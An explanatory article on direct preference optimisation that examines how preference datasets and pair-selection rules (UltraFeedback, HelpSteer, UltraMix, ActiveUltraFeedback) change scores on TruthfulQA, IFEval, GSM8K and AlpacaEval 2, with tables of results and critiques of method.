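# Preference data and benchmark scores after direct preference optimisation: truthfulness, instruction following, mathematics and chat quality

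## What are DPO and preference data, and what do the four benchmarks test?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a language model that can already answer questions. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labelled as better, and trains the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. It needs little more than a file of pairs and a few hours on a small cluster of graphics processors, and developers of open models (models whose weights anyone can download) soon widely adopted it.

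Much of the work has since moved from the method to the pairs. Researchers build a new set of pairs, train a model on it, and report how its scores on standard tests change. Four tests recur: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, IFEval for instruction following, GSM8K for mathematics and AlpacaEval 2 for the quality of chat answers. The published tables make the effect of better pairs on truthfulness and instruction following look clearer than it is. Most of the public evidence also comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a size that a university group can afford to train.

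### The starting model and the preference pair

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. After its first training on a large body of text, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers next train it to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DPO usually starts from the resulting model, and researchers measure any gain against that model's scores.

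The SFT step matters a good deal. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) tried applying DPO directly to Mistral 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, without SFT. The model learned nothing useful from the pairs and did very badly on chat benchmarks. When they ran SFT first, DPO produced one of the best small chat models of its time.

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For example, the prompt might be a request to say, in at most twenty words, whether people use only a tenth of their brains. The chosen answer could be that they do not, since scans show activity throughout the brain. The rejected answer could be that they do, and that the rest lies idle. Both answers keep to the word limit, but only the chosen one is true.

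### The DPO loss

Before DPO, developers usually trained language models on such pairs in two stages. They first trained a reward model, which gives any answer a single score for quality. They then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that an annotator's probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their two rewards.

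Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward model can drop out of the calculation. For any reward *r*, the language model that best balances reward against the penalty has a known form, and solving that form for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term, which would be very expensive to compute, depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only the probabilities of the two answers, and training can minimise it directly:

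$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) \big) \big]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the chosen answer and *y_l* the rejected one (*w* and *l* for "win" and "lose").
- 𝒟 is the dataset of pairs, and 𝔼 stands for the average over it.
- π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer *y* after the prompt *x*; θ stands for the parameters that training changes.
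- π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model.
- Δ_w is the change in the logarithm of the chosen answer's probability, measured against the reference model: log π_θ(*y_w* | *x*) − log π_ref(*y_w* | *x*). Δ_l is the same change for the rejected answer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
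- β is a positive number that sets how closely training holds the model to the reference model. Tunstall and colleagues used 0.1.

The probability of a whole answer is tiny, so its natural logarithm is easier to work with. The table gives invented log-probabilities for the pair about the brain during training, with β = 0.1. The last two columns show two different states that training might reach.

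| | At the start | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen answer | −40 | −38 | −44 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −35 | −43 | −49 |
| Change for the chosen answer, against the reference | 0 | +2 | −4 |
| Change for the rejected answer, against the reference | 0 | −8 | −14 |
| β × (difference between the two changes) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss for this pair | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

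At the start, the model and its reference are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. In outcome A, the chosen answer has become more probable and the rejected one much less probable. The difference between the changes is 10, which becomes 1.0 when multiplied by β, and the loss falls to 0.313. Outcome B has the same loss, although the true answer is now less probable than it was before training, because the false answer's probability has fallen by a larger factor. The probability that both answers lost must have gone to answers outside the pair, and the loss for this pair is the same whatever those answers contain.

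With β = 0.5, the same shift of 10 would give a value of 5 inside the logistic function and a loss of about 0.007, so the pair would have almost no further effect on the model. A larger β therefore keeps the model near its reference, because a smaller shift is enough to bring the loss close to zero.

The DPO formula has no term for truth or for following instructions. It uses only the probabilities of two whole answers under two models, and the label that marks which answer was preferred. If the labels are swapped, the same procedure will train the model to claim that nine tenths of the brain lies idle. The label also doesn't record why an answer was preferred. If the chosen answer is true, polite and twice as long as the other, the loss falls when the model shifts towards any of these qualities, and only a comparison across many pairs can separate them. Rafailov and colleagues open with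 the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. They argue that a model should learn that the misconception exists, but should not repeat it in half of its answers. DPO can help with this only if the labels favour answers that don't repeat the misconception.

### How developers make the pairs: UltraFeedback

Much of this research uses UltraFeedback, a dataset that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built without human annotators. They took 63,967 prompts from six existing collections. Three supplied general requests, including 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, an archive of users' conversations with ChatGPT. A fourth, FLAN, supplied a wide range of language tasks. For truthfulness, they took the training questions from FalseQA and all the questions from TruthfulQA, so the training data includes the questions from one of the four benchmarks.

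For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. They deliberately chose models of widely varying strength, from GPT-4, then the strongest available, to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. They also wanted weak and strong models from the same family, so that a particular writing style would not always go with a particular level of quality. Before answering, each model also received a randomly drawn principle, such as a reminder to be truthful.

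GPT-4 then acted as an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares other models' answers. It scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects. Instruction following meant keeping to what the prompt required. Truthfulness meant agreeing with the prompt and with real-world knowledge, without self-contradiction. Honesty meant admitting uncertainty where there was some, and helpfulness meant giving useful and correct information. To make the ratings more consistent, Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4 written standards for each score, showed it all four answers at once and required it to give a rationale for its ratings.

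Tunstall and colleagues turned these ratings into preference pairs by averaging each answer's ratings on the four aspects, taking the answer with the highest average as chosen, and drawing the rejected answer at random from the other three. They preferred a random draw to the worst answer because it gave more variety and made the task harder. The training part of this version has 61,100 pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). Many later studies use this version or a close variant.

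Because the scores are averaged, the chosen answer can be the less truthful one. Suppose one answer scores 5 for instruction following, 3 for truthfulness, 3 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, an average of 4.0. Another scores 3, 5, 4 and 3, an average of 3.75, so the first is chosen. Truthfulness makes up a quarter of the average, and the resulting pair doesn't show which aspect decided the label. Another weakness is that the rejected answer is drawn at random, so it may be nearly as good as the chosen one.

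*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training on UltraFeedback as distillation from more capable models, in which a small model learns to resemble stronger ones, rather than as learning from human feedback. Some of the apparent effect of good preferences may therefore come from imitating stronger models.

### Human labels

Another option is to ask people. HelpSteer, which the chip company NVIDIA released a month after UltraFeedback, relied on human annotators who first had to pass a training course and preliminary assignments. For its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people independently compared the pair of answers in each of more than 40,000 samples, on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. Annotators could look up facts on the internet but could not use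 language models. The researchers kept the three most similar verdicts on each sample and discarded the sample if even these differed widely.

They report very high agreement between annotators (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect). They acknowledge that part of this agreement comes from the filtering, which removed disputed cases.

Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-4's labels limit the quality of UltraFeedback. GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it, and it picks the right answer only 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, a test for models that judge answers. The bias is a fair concern, but the 86.0% is weaker evidence because Wang and colleagues later dismiss RewardBench in the same paper as saturated and full of artefacts.

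Human labels show no clear advantage in an outside check either. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an independent reward model over several public datasets and found that it agreed with the order of chosen and rejected answers in only 70 to 80% of pairs, in both UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. This comparison is limited because the reward model makes mistakes of its own. HelpSteer's annotators also rated answers one aspect at a time, so its pairs, too, depend on an average computed afterwards.

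Cost has probably mattered more than accuracy in the choice between human and model labels. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about $0.67 for one human preference label, and puts the cost of scoring a sample against a reference answer from GPT-4o at about $0.005. For 61,100 samples, that is roughly $41,000 for human labels and $300 for scoring against reference answers.

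### Answers from the model in training

Preference datasets differ in who writes the answers as well as who labels them. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues first outlined, the starting model writes both answers. UltraFeedback's answers come from a pool of other models, and many of them may be unlike anything a small model would write. Researchers call answers from the model being trained "on-policy" data. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, found that including such answers improved results after DPO.

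The benefit is not universal. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared UltraFeedback's answers with answers from the model in training, and had the same small ranking model label both sets, so that only the origin of the answers differed. They measured the outcome with AlpacaEval 2 alone. A single round of training gave these win rates:

| Starting model | Before DPO | With UltraFeedback's answers | With the model's own answers |
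|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained extensively, gained most from training on its own answers. The Zephyr starting model gained more from other models' answers, and Phi-2 got slightly worse when trained on its own. Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training, in which the variety of the preference pairs matters first and their quality matters later. A simpler explanation that also fits these figures is that weak models produce few good answers.

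Developers still train models with DPO on judged pairs. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe two Japanese models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active at a time. They trained both with SFT and then DPO, without reinforcement learning. Each model wrote four answers to a prompt, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

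The researchers dropped helpfulness prompts whose best answer scored 6 or less, or whose best and worst scores differed by less than two points. They also removed pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not simply learn to write longer answers. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model, and they set β to 0.5.

Almost every choice has changed from the Zephyr recipe: the source of the answers, the judge, the rule for picking the rejected answer, and β. The role of truth has changed much less. The judge's instructions list correctness as one of six qualities under helpfulness, alongside qualities such as depth and creativity.

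### The four benchmarks

GSM8K consists of school-level word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. A program compares the final number in the model's answer with the known solution.

IFEval consists of prompts with verifiable instructions, which are ones a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The program checks only these requirements, so a false or useless answer can pass.

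TruthfulQA consists of questions that tend to draw false answers, often because of a common misconception. Public rankings of open models have used its multiple-choice form, which is scored from the probabilities the model assigns to listed true and false answers, not from an answer it writes.

AlpacaEval 2 gives a model open-ended requests like those people send to a chatbot, and an LLM judge compares each answer with a reference model's. The usual score is the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the share of comparisons the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's.

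The four scores do not move together. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used the same 8-billion-parameter starting model, UltraFeedback prompts and pool of 30 models throughout, and varied only the pair selection, the rule that decides which two answers to a prompt become a pair. When they paired the best-rated answer with the worst-rated one, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 28.9 percentage points, TruthfulQA by 15.0 and GSM8K by 2.2, but IFEval fell by 1.6. With two answers drawn at random, TruthfulQA rose by only 5.6 points, but IFEval rose by 2.8. The fall in IFEval is surprising because the judge had rated every answer for instruction following as well as truthfulness.

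The effect of a preference dataset on each benchmark can also depend on the starting model. Djuhera and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback under the same settings. TruthfulQA rose for both, by 3.4 points for the one based on Llama and 2.3 for the one based on Qwen, but IFEval fell by 0.9 points for the Llama model and rose by 7.7 for the Qwen model. How much of any such change comes from the preference pairs, and how much from the model, the training settings, the benchmark's scoring method, or chance?

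## Which published preference datasets raise which scores?

The most direct way to find out what preference pairs contribute is to fix the starting model and the training settings, and change only the dataset. Djuhera and colleagues, who presented their comparison at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, did this with five public datasets. They took Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, ran SFT on a public set of example answers called TuluSFT, and then ran DPO from the resulting model once for each dataset:

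- TuluDPO combines pairs from more than seven sources, including UltraFeedback. The team behind *Tulu 3* assembled it for training Llama-3.1 models.
- ORPO, which shares its name with another training method, draws on several public datasets and keeps pairs whose chosen answer reached a minimum score.
- UltraFeedback is the GPT-4-rated dataset already described.
- HelpSteer, here in its second version, has human ratings of each answer on five aspects.
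- Code-Preference-Pairs sets a working program against a copy with deliberately inserted bugs.

The table gives the scores, with the highest in each column in bold. MATH is a set of mathematics problems much harder than those in GSM8K.

| Training data | Pairs | TruthfulQA | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 46.84 | 72.45 | 76.19 | 12.08 |
| TuluDPO | 272,898 | **56.78** | **80.35** | 79.48 | **22.66** |
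| ORPO | 44,218 | 52.26 | 71.65 | **81.96** | 20.39 |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 | 50.26 | 71.59 | 78.47 | 18.81 |
| HelpSteer | 10,681 | 47.43 | 73.93 | 76.88 | 14.88 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 | 56.15 | 69.90 | 76.35 | 15.11 |

TuluDPO raised TruthfulQA by 9.9 points and IFEval by 7.9. The ORPO dataset gave the best GSM8K score. All five datasets raised TruthfulQA, including the one that contains only code, but three of them, including UltraFeedback, lowered IFEval. The study has no AlpacaEval 2 scores, so a dataset that mainly improves chat answers could look weaker here than it is.

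TuluDPO had some advantage because the example answers for SFT and the training settings came from the same project. Djuhera and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, six of which had gone through SFT on other data. Among the five datasets, TuluDPO gave the highest TruthfulQA and IFEval scores on every model, so that advantage can't fully explain its lead. ORPO's lead on GSM8K was less consistent, appearing on only three of the eight models.

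### Size, prompts and answers change together

The settings were the same for every dataset, but the amount of training varied. Each Llama run made one pass through its data in batches of 128 pairs, so the model was updated about 2,130 times on TuluDPO and 83 times on HelpSteer. Djuhera and colleagues report no run on a smaller sample of TuluDPO, which would have helped to separate the effect of its size from that of its content.

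An older comparison suggests that dataset size can greatly affect TruthfulQA scores. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Tulu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, on 14 datasets. For a second experiment, they cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs to save computing, so three datasets have results at two sizes: StackExchange (answers from online question forums), HH-RLHF (human comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic) and Nectar (answers ranked by GPT-4).

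| Dataset | Full size | Truthfulness, full size | Truthfulness, 60,908 pairs | Instruction following, full size | Instruction following, 60,908 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 67.4 | 56.2 | 44.6 | 46.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 65.6 | 60.0 | 45.4 | 46.6 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 47.8 | 48.4 |

The starting model scored 56.6 for truthfulness, which Ivison and colleagues measured with TruthfulQA. The gain from StackExchange disappeared in the smaller sample, while the score with Nectar barely fell. Size clearly helps with some datasets, and it may explain part of TuluDPO's lead on TruthfulQA. It is less likely to explain TuluDPO's gain on IFEval, since instruction following was slightly better with the smaller sample in all three cases. But the instruction-following score averages AlpacaEval 1, AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, so IFEval alone may have changed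 differently.

The datasets also differ in their prompts, which Djuhera and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger open model, sort by task. Mathematics makes up 28.9% of ORPO (roughly 12,800 pairs) and 16.7% of TuluDPO (roughly 45,600). The researchers suggest that the number of mathematics pairs, and perhaps their quality, matters more than their share of the dataset. This fits the results on MATH, where TuluDPO did best, but not on GSM8K, where ORPO did better than TuluDPO with about a quarter as many mathematics pairs. UltraFeedback raised the MATH score by 6.7 points with only about 2,200 mathematics pairs, so some of the improvement probably comes from pairs unrelated to mathematics.

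The datasets also differ in which models wrote the answers and which judges labelled them. The table of scores is therefore a fair guide to which dataset to download, but it gives little evidence of why one works better than another.

### Which findings from 2024 have held?

UltraFeedback ranked first in the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, raising truthfulness from 56.6 to 69.3 and instruction following from 44.2 to 52.8. They concluded that preference training affects these two abilities most and does little for factual knowledge or reasoning.

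The TruthfulQA finding has held up well. Twelve of the 14 datasets in the earlier study raised the score, as did all five in the newer Llama comparison. The instruction-following finding needs more care, because two of the three tests in that average measure judged chat quality. On IFEval alone, one dataset in the newer study clearly raised the score, another raised it slightly and the other three lowered it.

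Ivison and colleagues now look too pessimistic about reasoning. They measured it with GSM8K and a set of difficult general tasks, and most datasets changed the score by less than three points. Newer datasets, which contain more mathematics and were tested with a different starting model, have raised GSM8K scores by as much as 5.8 points and MATH scores by as much as 10.6. Factual knowledge has barely changed, with the best of the five newer datasets adding 1.2 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

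They also found that datasets with answers and labels from language models generally did better than human-labelled ones. This is harder to judge because the human-labelled HelpSteer was one of the smallest datasets in both comparisons, and its size may explain its modest results. Human votes can also favour things that developers don't want. When Ivison and colleagues trained on votes that volunteers cast in 2023 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, the instruction-following score rose to 50.8, but the safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3.

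Djuhera and colleagues briefly tested a newer, larger human-labelled dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference from Wang and colleagues, using only its single-turn conversations. The Llama model trained on it averaged 63.46 on the group of six benchmarks that includes TruthfulQA and GSM8K, compared with 66.30 when trained on TuluDPO. On the group that includes IFEval and MATH, it averaged 39.21, compared with 40.66. The training settings differed, so these gaps are only a rough guide. Instead of using DPO, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on their pairs and then used reinforcement learning, which they had earlier found to work substantially better with similar data. A dataset can be useful for training reward models and still give ordinary results with DPO.

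In 2024, Ivison and colleagues formed UltraFeedback's preference pairs in two ways, using either GPT-4's single overall score for each answer or the average of its scores on separate aspects. This comparison is cleaner than the others because the prompts and available answers stayed the same. Pairs based on the average led to benchmark scores of 69.3 for truthfulness and 52.8 for instruction following, compared with 67.6 and 51.1 for pairs based on the overall score. They also reported that the quality of the judgements mattered more than the quality of the models that wrote the answers. Djuhera and colleagues later tested the labels more directly.

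### Checking the labels

Djuhera and colleagues audited the labels with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its rankings matched 70 to 80% of the labels in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, and no more than that in TuluDPO and ORPO. Agreement was higher for the code dataset, probably because an inserted bug is easier to recognise than a slightly worse explanation.

This doesn't mean that 20 to 30% of the labels are wrong, because many pairs are close to a tie, and GPT-4 sometimes gave both of UltraFeedback's answers the same score. Djuhera and colleagues also cite a human agreement rate of only 59 to 68% for UltraFeedback. FsfairX isn't fully independent, since its training data included UltraFeedback. A second reward model, Skywork, gave a broadly similar spread of score differences on TuluDPO and ORPO, but with more extreme disagreements.

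For a more useful test, Djuhera and colleagues removed every pair in which FsfairX preferred the rejected answer and trained the same Llama model again. The table shows how many points each score gained or lost compared with training on the full dataset.

| Dataset | TruthfulQA | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | +4.5 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| ORPO | +4.6 | +1.5 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
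| UltraFeedback | +4.5 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| HelpSteer | +0.8 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | +1.2 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

This is the best evidence in the study that better labels raise scores, because the remaining pairs keep their original prompts and answers. The effect on TruthfulQA is large and almost identical for three datasets. Nearly all the other changes are positive, but most are below two points.

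The study reports no control run with the same number of pairs removed at random. Training on fewer pairs probably didn't cause the TruthfulQA gains, because the results from Ivison and colleagues suggest that a smaller dataset leaves that score unchanged or lowers it. Djuhera and colleagues also don't report whether the filter changed the typical length or style of the chosen answers, which is a more serious gap. FsfairX may have removed false answers, or it may have removed answers of a kind that TruthfulQA happens to penalise.

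### How UltraMix was filtered

Djuhera and colleagues then used these scores to build a dataset of their own, UltraMix, from all five sources. They worked in this order:

1. They kept a pair only if Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had rated the prompt "good" or "excellent" and harder than "very easy", and FsfairX had scored the chosen answer above the rejected one.
2. They removed pairs whose chosen answer had a low score for its dataset. The cut fell at the 25th percentile for the four general datasets, and at the 80th for the code dataset, so that code would not take up too much of the mixture.
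3. They removed duplicate prompts, keeping the copy with the highest-scoring chosen answer. This mattered because TuluDPO and UltraFeedback overlap. About 170,000 pairs remained.
4. They added 17,000 pairs, mainly to restore mathematics and code, again requiring the chosen answer to have the higher score.
5. They added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high-scoring chosen answers, and this time accepted prompts rated only "average". The final mixture has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO.

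The next table compares three versions of UltraMix with TuluDPO, both in full and without its disputed pairs.

| Training data | TruthfulQA | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 56.78 | 80.35 | 79.48 | 22.66 |
| TuluDPO without disputed pairs | 61.31 | 80.74 | 80.74 | 22.79 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 61.45 | 79.38 | 79.98 | 21.22 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | **63.85** | 80.19 | 80.93 | 22.03 |
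| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 63.32 | **81.13** | **82.48** | **23.56** |

The first version raised TruthfulQA by 4.7 points over TuluDPO but lowered IFEval by one point. Simpler filtering, which only removed the disputed pairs from TuluDPO and added no other dataset, gave almost the same TruthfulQA score and better results on the other three benchmarks.

Djuhera and colleagues attribute the lower IFEval score to a smaller share of information-seeking and reasoning tasks, which they treat as instruction following. By their count, information seeking fell from 38.3% of TuluDPO to 31.4% of the first UltraMix, and reasoning fell from 9.1% to 5.6%. They attribute the final improvement to the last 3,000 pairs.

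This is doubtful because information seeking makes up about half of UltraFeedback, yet training on UltraFeedback lowered IFEval scores. The information-seeking label describes what a user wants to know, while IFEval tests whether an answer meets requirements such as a word limit. The last 3,000 pairs also account for only about 24 model updates, yet GSM8K and MATH scores each rose by about 1.5 points along with IFEval.

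The published proportions of the mixtures don't match the description either. In the last step, UltraFeedback's share falls from 9.20% to 4.42% and TuluDPO's rises from 76.17% to 81.13%. That is almost 9,000 fewer pairs from UltraFeedback and nearly 12,000 more from TuluDPO. Adding 3,000 pairs could not cause these changes. Either the final dataset differs from the previous version in ways the researchers don't describe, or the published shares are wrong. Either way, the results don't isolate the effect of the last 3,000 pairs.

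### Is "quality" one quantity?

The recipe uses the same word for a clear prompt, a good chosen answer, and a label that puts two answers in the right order. These often go together, since clearer prompts tended to have higher-scoring chosen answers. But two excellent answers make a bad pair if the wrong one is marked as chosen, even though the prompt and both answers would pass most quality checks.

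Djuhera and colleagues tested some of the filters separately on the Llama model. When they left out only the check on the order of the labels, TruthfulQA fell from 63.32 to 56.80, almost exactly TuluDPO's score, while IFEval fell from 81.13 to 79.93. Together with the tests on single datasets, this suggests that TruthfulQA depends heavily on which answer the labels favour, and that IFEval depends on it much less.

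However, checking the order of the labels was not enough by itself. Training on a mixture filtered only this way gave 57.43 on TruthfulQA and 13.82 on MATH, but GSM8K dropped to 74.97, below the starting model's score. Filtering only by prompt quality gave 58.44 on TruthfulQA and 20.17 on MATH. Neither mixture beat TuluDPO on average.

The mixture's poor mathematics scores are hard to explain. The same label check had improved the MATH score for each of the five datasets separately, and the mixture scored below even the lowest of those five results, 15.33. The datasets may interfere with each other, or the mixture may have had too few useful mathematics pairs. The result could also be due to chance or a mistake, and the study reports no repeated runs that could help check this.

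Filtering for quality can also change which tasks a model trains on. FsfairX gave higher scores to answers to difficult prompts, whether chosen or rejected, so setting a minimum score for the chosen answer removes more of the easier prompts.

Which dataset is better depends on the benchmark, so it makes little sense to rank them by a single number. HelpSteer's human ratings improved IFEval scores more than UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings did, but improved TruthfulQA scores less.

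### Does it matter that the recipe followed the scores?

Djuhera and colleagues found that training on the first UltraMix gave results that fell short on IFEval and code, so they changed the mixture and reported new scores on the same benchmarks. This is a normal way to develop a dataset, but it makes the final scores weaker evidence. If researchers try several versions and keep the best, part of its advantage may be luck on those particular tests, and the advantage is likely to shrink on new ones.

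The finished dataset also gave the best average on all six models tested beyond the two used to develop it, so the recipe is unlikely to suit only one or two models. These tests don't address the other concern, because the benchmarks were the same throughout.

The problem affects some results more than others. UltraMix's advantage on TruthfulQA was already 4.7 points in the first version, before any correction, and removing the disputed pairs from TuluDPO produced nearly the same gain. On IFEval, UltraMix overtook TuluDPO only in the third version, by 0.8 points on the Llama model, after the researchers had set out to raise that score. An instruction-following benchmark that was not used to design the recipe would be a much better test of that lead.

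## What makes one pair of answers better training material than another?

ActiveUltraFeedback gives cleaner evidence on this question than a comparison of public datasets because Melikidze and colleagues varied only the pair selection rule. The experiment covered about 61,000 prompts and started from the SFT version of Tulu 3.

The 30 models that wrote the answers range from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, so most prompts received both excellent and very poor answers. A large open model, Qwen3-235B, rated every answer from 1 to 5 on UltraFeedback's four aspects, and the researchers averaged the ratings. They weighted each possible rating by the probability the judge gave it, so a 60% probability of a 5 and a 40% probability of a 4 counted as 4.6. This let them rank answers that would otherwise have tied.

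### Nine rules for selecting a pair

Rating 30 answers to every prompt takes a lot of work, so five of the nine rules use predicted ratings instead. The predictions come from 20 small networks that share one frozen language model. Disagreement among the networks indicates uncertainty, so each answer has a range of plausible ratings. After every 64 prompts, the judge's verdicts on the selected pairs become new training data for the networks.

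DeltaQwen pairs answers from a larger and a smaller model in the same family and labels the larger model's answer as the better one, so it needs no predictions or judge. This follows the idea, proposed by Geng, Ivison and colleagues in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), that the larger model usually writes better answers.

| Rule | How it forms a pair | Answers to rate per prompt |
|---|---|---|
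| Random | Takes any two answers | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | Draws four answers, then pairs the best-rated with one of the other three at random | 4 |
| MaxMin | Pairs the best-rated of all 30 answers with the worst-rated | 30 |
| DeltaQwen | Always prefers the answer from Qwen3 32B to the one from Qwen3 0.6B | 0 |
| InfoMax | Takes the two answers whose comparison has the least certain outcome | 2 |
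| DTS | Draws a plausible rating for each answer and takes the top one, then draws again for a second top answer | 2 |
| MaxMinLCB | Takes the answer with the best worst case against its rivals, then the rival that might most plausibly beat it | 2 |
| DRTS | Draws plausible ratings twice, and takes the top answer from one draw and the bottom answer from the other | 2 |
| DeltaUCB | Takes the two answers with the widest gap that the predictions allow | 2 |

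InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best of several options by comparing two at a time. Melikidze and colleagues designed DRTS and DeltaUCB to look instead for pairs of answers with a wide gap in quality.

The next table shows the average rating of the chosen and rejected answers, along with the score changes in percentage points. Rows are ordered from the widest quality gap to the narrowest.

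| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | TruthfulQA | IFEval | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 | +15.0 | −1.6 | +2.2 | +28.9 | +11.1 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 | +14.3 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +25.9 | +12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 | +13.7 | +2.5 | +4.0 | +28.1 | +12.0 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 | +13.0 | +4.7 | +5.5 | +31.6 | +13.7 |
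| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 | +5.6 | +2.8 | +2.4 | +7.7 | +4.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 | +3.9 | −0.1 | +3.7 | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 | +1.8 | +1.9 | +1.1 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 | +1.3 | +3.4 | +1.1 | +3.7 | +2.3 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 | +0.6 | +1.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +1.6 |

The mean gain was at least 11 points when the average gap was above 1.6, and less than 5 points when it was below 1. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other sets of prompts, and the same four rules did best each time, with mean gains of 8.8 to 14.9 points compared with 0.8 to 5.4 for the rest. IFEval is the only benchmark whose scores show no clear relation to the gap.

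DTS and MaxMinLCB found some of the best answers in the pool but paired them with others that were almost as good, and the model learned very little from these pairs.

The best comparison in the table is between UltraFeedback's rule and DRTS. Both rules draw on all 30 models, and their chosen answers have the same average rating, 4.75, but the rejected answers average 3.81 under UltraFeedback's rule and 1.97 under DRTS. The mean gain was 3.6 points with UltraFeedback's rule and 12.7 with DRTS. The researchers tuned three of DRTS's settings to the scores after DPO, which gave it an advantage. But five repeated runs gave an average gain of 11.4, so a lucky choice of settings can't explain much of the difference.

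Random and DeltaQwen also have almost equal chosen ratings, 4.52 and 4.55, but their mean gains were 4.6 and 13.7 points. This comparison is harder to interpret because all of DeltaQwen's chosen answers come from one strong model, Qwen3 32B. Training can teach the starting model to write like Qwen3 32B, including habits unrelated to quality. Much of DeltaQwen's lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the LLM judge may favour that style. DeltaQwen still gained considerably more on the other three benchmarks, with an average of 7.7 points compared with 3.6 for Random.

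### What happens when every answer comes from a strong model?

Melikidze and colleagues also ran DRTS with smaller pools of answering models. This separates the strength of the models from the variety among them.

| Models that wrote the answers | TruthfulQA | IFEval | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | +12.9 | +1.9 | +6.0 | +24.0 |
| 15 largest | −0.3 | −0.1 | +1.1 | +5.9 |
| 15 smallest | +10.0 | +3.6 | +5.0 | +10.5 |
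| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +11.4 | +2.5 | +7.0 | +15.2 |

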